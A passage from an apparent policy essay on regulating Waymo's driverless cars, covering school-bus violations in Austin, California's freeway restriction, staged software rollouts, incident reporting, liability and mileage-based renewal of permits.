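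The update may therefore have fixed the fault that Waymo identified in October while the cars continued to pass buses for another reason. A tester who checked only the software would have missed the remote assistant's mistake. A useful test would check whether the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals, with the remote staff working as usual.

Outsiders could challenge Waymo's account here because they had their own evidence. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on the Austin buses recorded the violations, and that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. Not every freeway closure has such cameras, so outsiders there depend more on the police, road crews and the company. Even with the recordings, the Austin district had no power to act on the violations. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and the company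 refused.

Neither case affected Waymo's injury-crash rate, because there were no injuries. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes hit a child (an invented figure), 24 passes would have only a 2.4% chance of injuring one. A fleet with this fault could keep an excellent crash record for years. Counting violations is better, but comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers also requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus, which neither the district nor Waymo has published.

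### Conditions for allowing the cars now

Relying on imperfect tools in the meantime is easiest to defend when it stays within the existing evidence. A company with a good record on city streets can keep driving there without automatically being allowed on freeways. A new release can start in a small part of the fleet. If 5% of Waymo's cars ran a release first, they would drive about 200,000 miles a week. A fault that appeared once in 10,000 miles would show up about 20 times in the first week, but a doubling of injury crashes would take more than a year to detect.

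Supporters of rapid deployment object that a small service prevents fewer crashes and takes longer to produce evidence. For these reasons, regulators should let a company expand when it has a strong record in similar conditions. The objection is weaker when the record is short, because nobody yet knows whether a larger fleet would prevent crashes or cause them.

Companies should also report more than crashes. The school-bus and freeway cases suggest a short list of dangerous acts to report even when nobody is hurt, such as entering a closed lane, passing a stopped school bus or ignoring a police officer. Each report should name the software release. The mileage reports that the IIHS wants would let others calculate rates per mile.

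Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets and make those that report most diligently look worst. Goedicke and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing to medical devices, whose makers must report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a public database. A dangerous junction endangers every company's cars, so a warning from one company can prevent crashes by the others. The second objection is harder to answer, but regulators can compare the reports with outside records such as bus cameras, and penalise companies for omitting incidents rather than for reporting many.

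These tools help only if an authority can withdraw permission quickly. A federal recall is often too slow because, as Koopman and Widen note, regulators tend to pursue one only after many complaints or several injuries. The school-bus recall came after the company had finished updating its cars, so it documented the fix but did not speed it up. California's restriction on freeway driving, by contrast, had an immediate effect.

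Officials may overreact to a frightening video. Three months without Waymo's service could mean about ten more serious crashes, which would get less attention than one robotaxi incident on the news. The authority should therefore be able to restrict particular roads, hours or software releases, and should publish what the company must show to have the restrictions lifted. Waymo has only a general description of what California wants, so it will be harder to judge whether a later decision to reopen the freeways is sound.

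People injured by these cars need a practical way to get compensation, particularly if they never agreed to the risk. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light should not have to find the defect in its neural network to be compensated. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer driver to the same standard of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. The fleet's overall record would not be a defence, just as forty years of careful driving do not excuse a person who causes a crash while drunk.

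Greater liability should fall mainly on companies with dangerous cars, since a company whose cars rarely injure people will pay few claims. This weakens the objection that liability could discourage companies from offering a service that saves lives. A more serious problem is that money can't make up for a death, and a rich company may be willing to pay claims rather than fix a hazard. Both compensation and the power to stop the cars are therefore needed.

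Finally, permission should end at a stated date or mileage unless the evidence justifies renewing it. Suppose a new company gets permission for 10 million driverless miles in cities like those where Waymo operates. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and the regulator could renew the permission only if the fleet had 27 or fewer. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with half their crash rate would almost always pass. A fleet that was only 20% safer would pass about a third of the time, so the regulator should decide in advance whether a fleet that narrowly fails must stop or may continue at the same size for longer. A deadline is also useful in case the company drives too little to reach the mileage.

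By the time of a review, thousands of passengers and drivers' former employers may depend on the service, and officials may find it hard to refuse renewal even if the figures are poor. Publishing the pass mark before the first mile is driven makes it harder for them to quietly renew a service that missed it. The software release in use at renewal may still be worse than the releases that earned the record, so the duty to report and the power to restrict the service have to continue after renewal.
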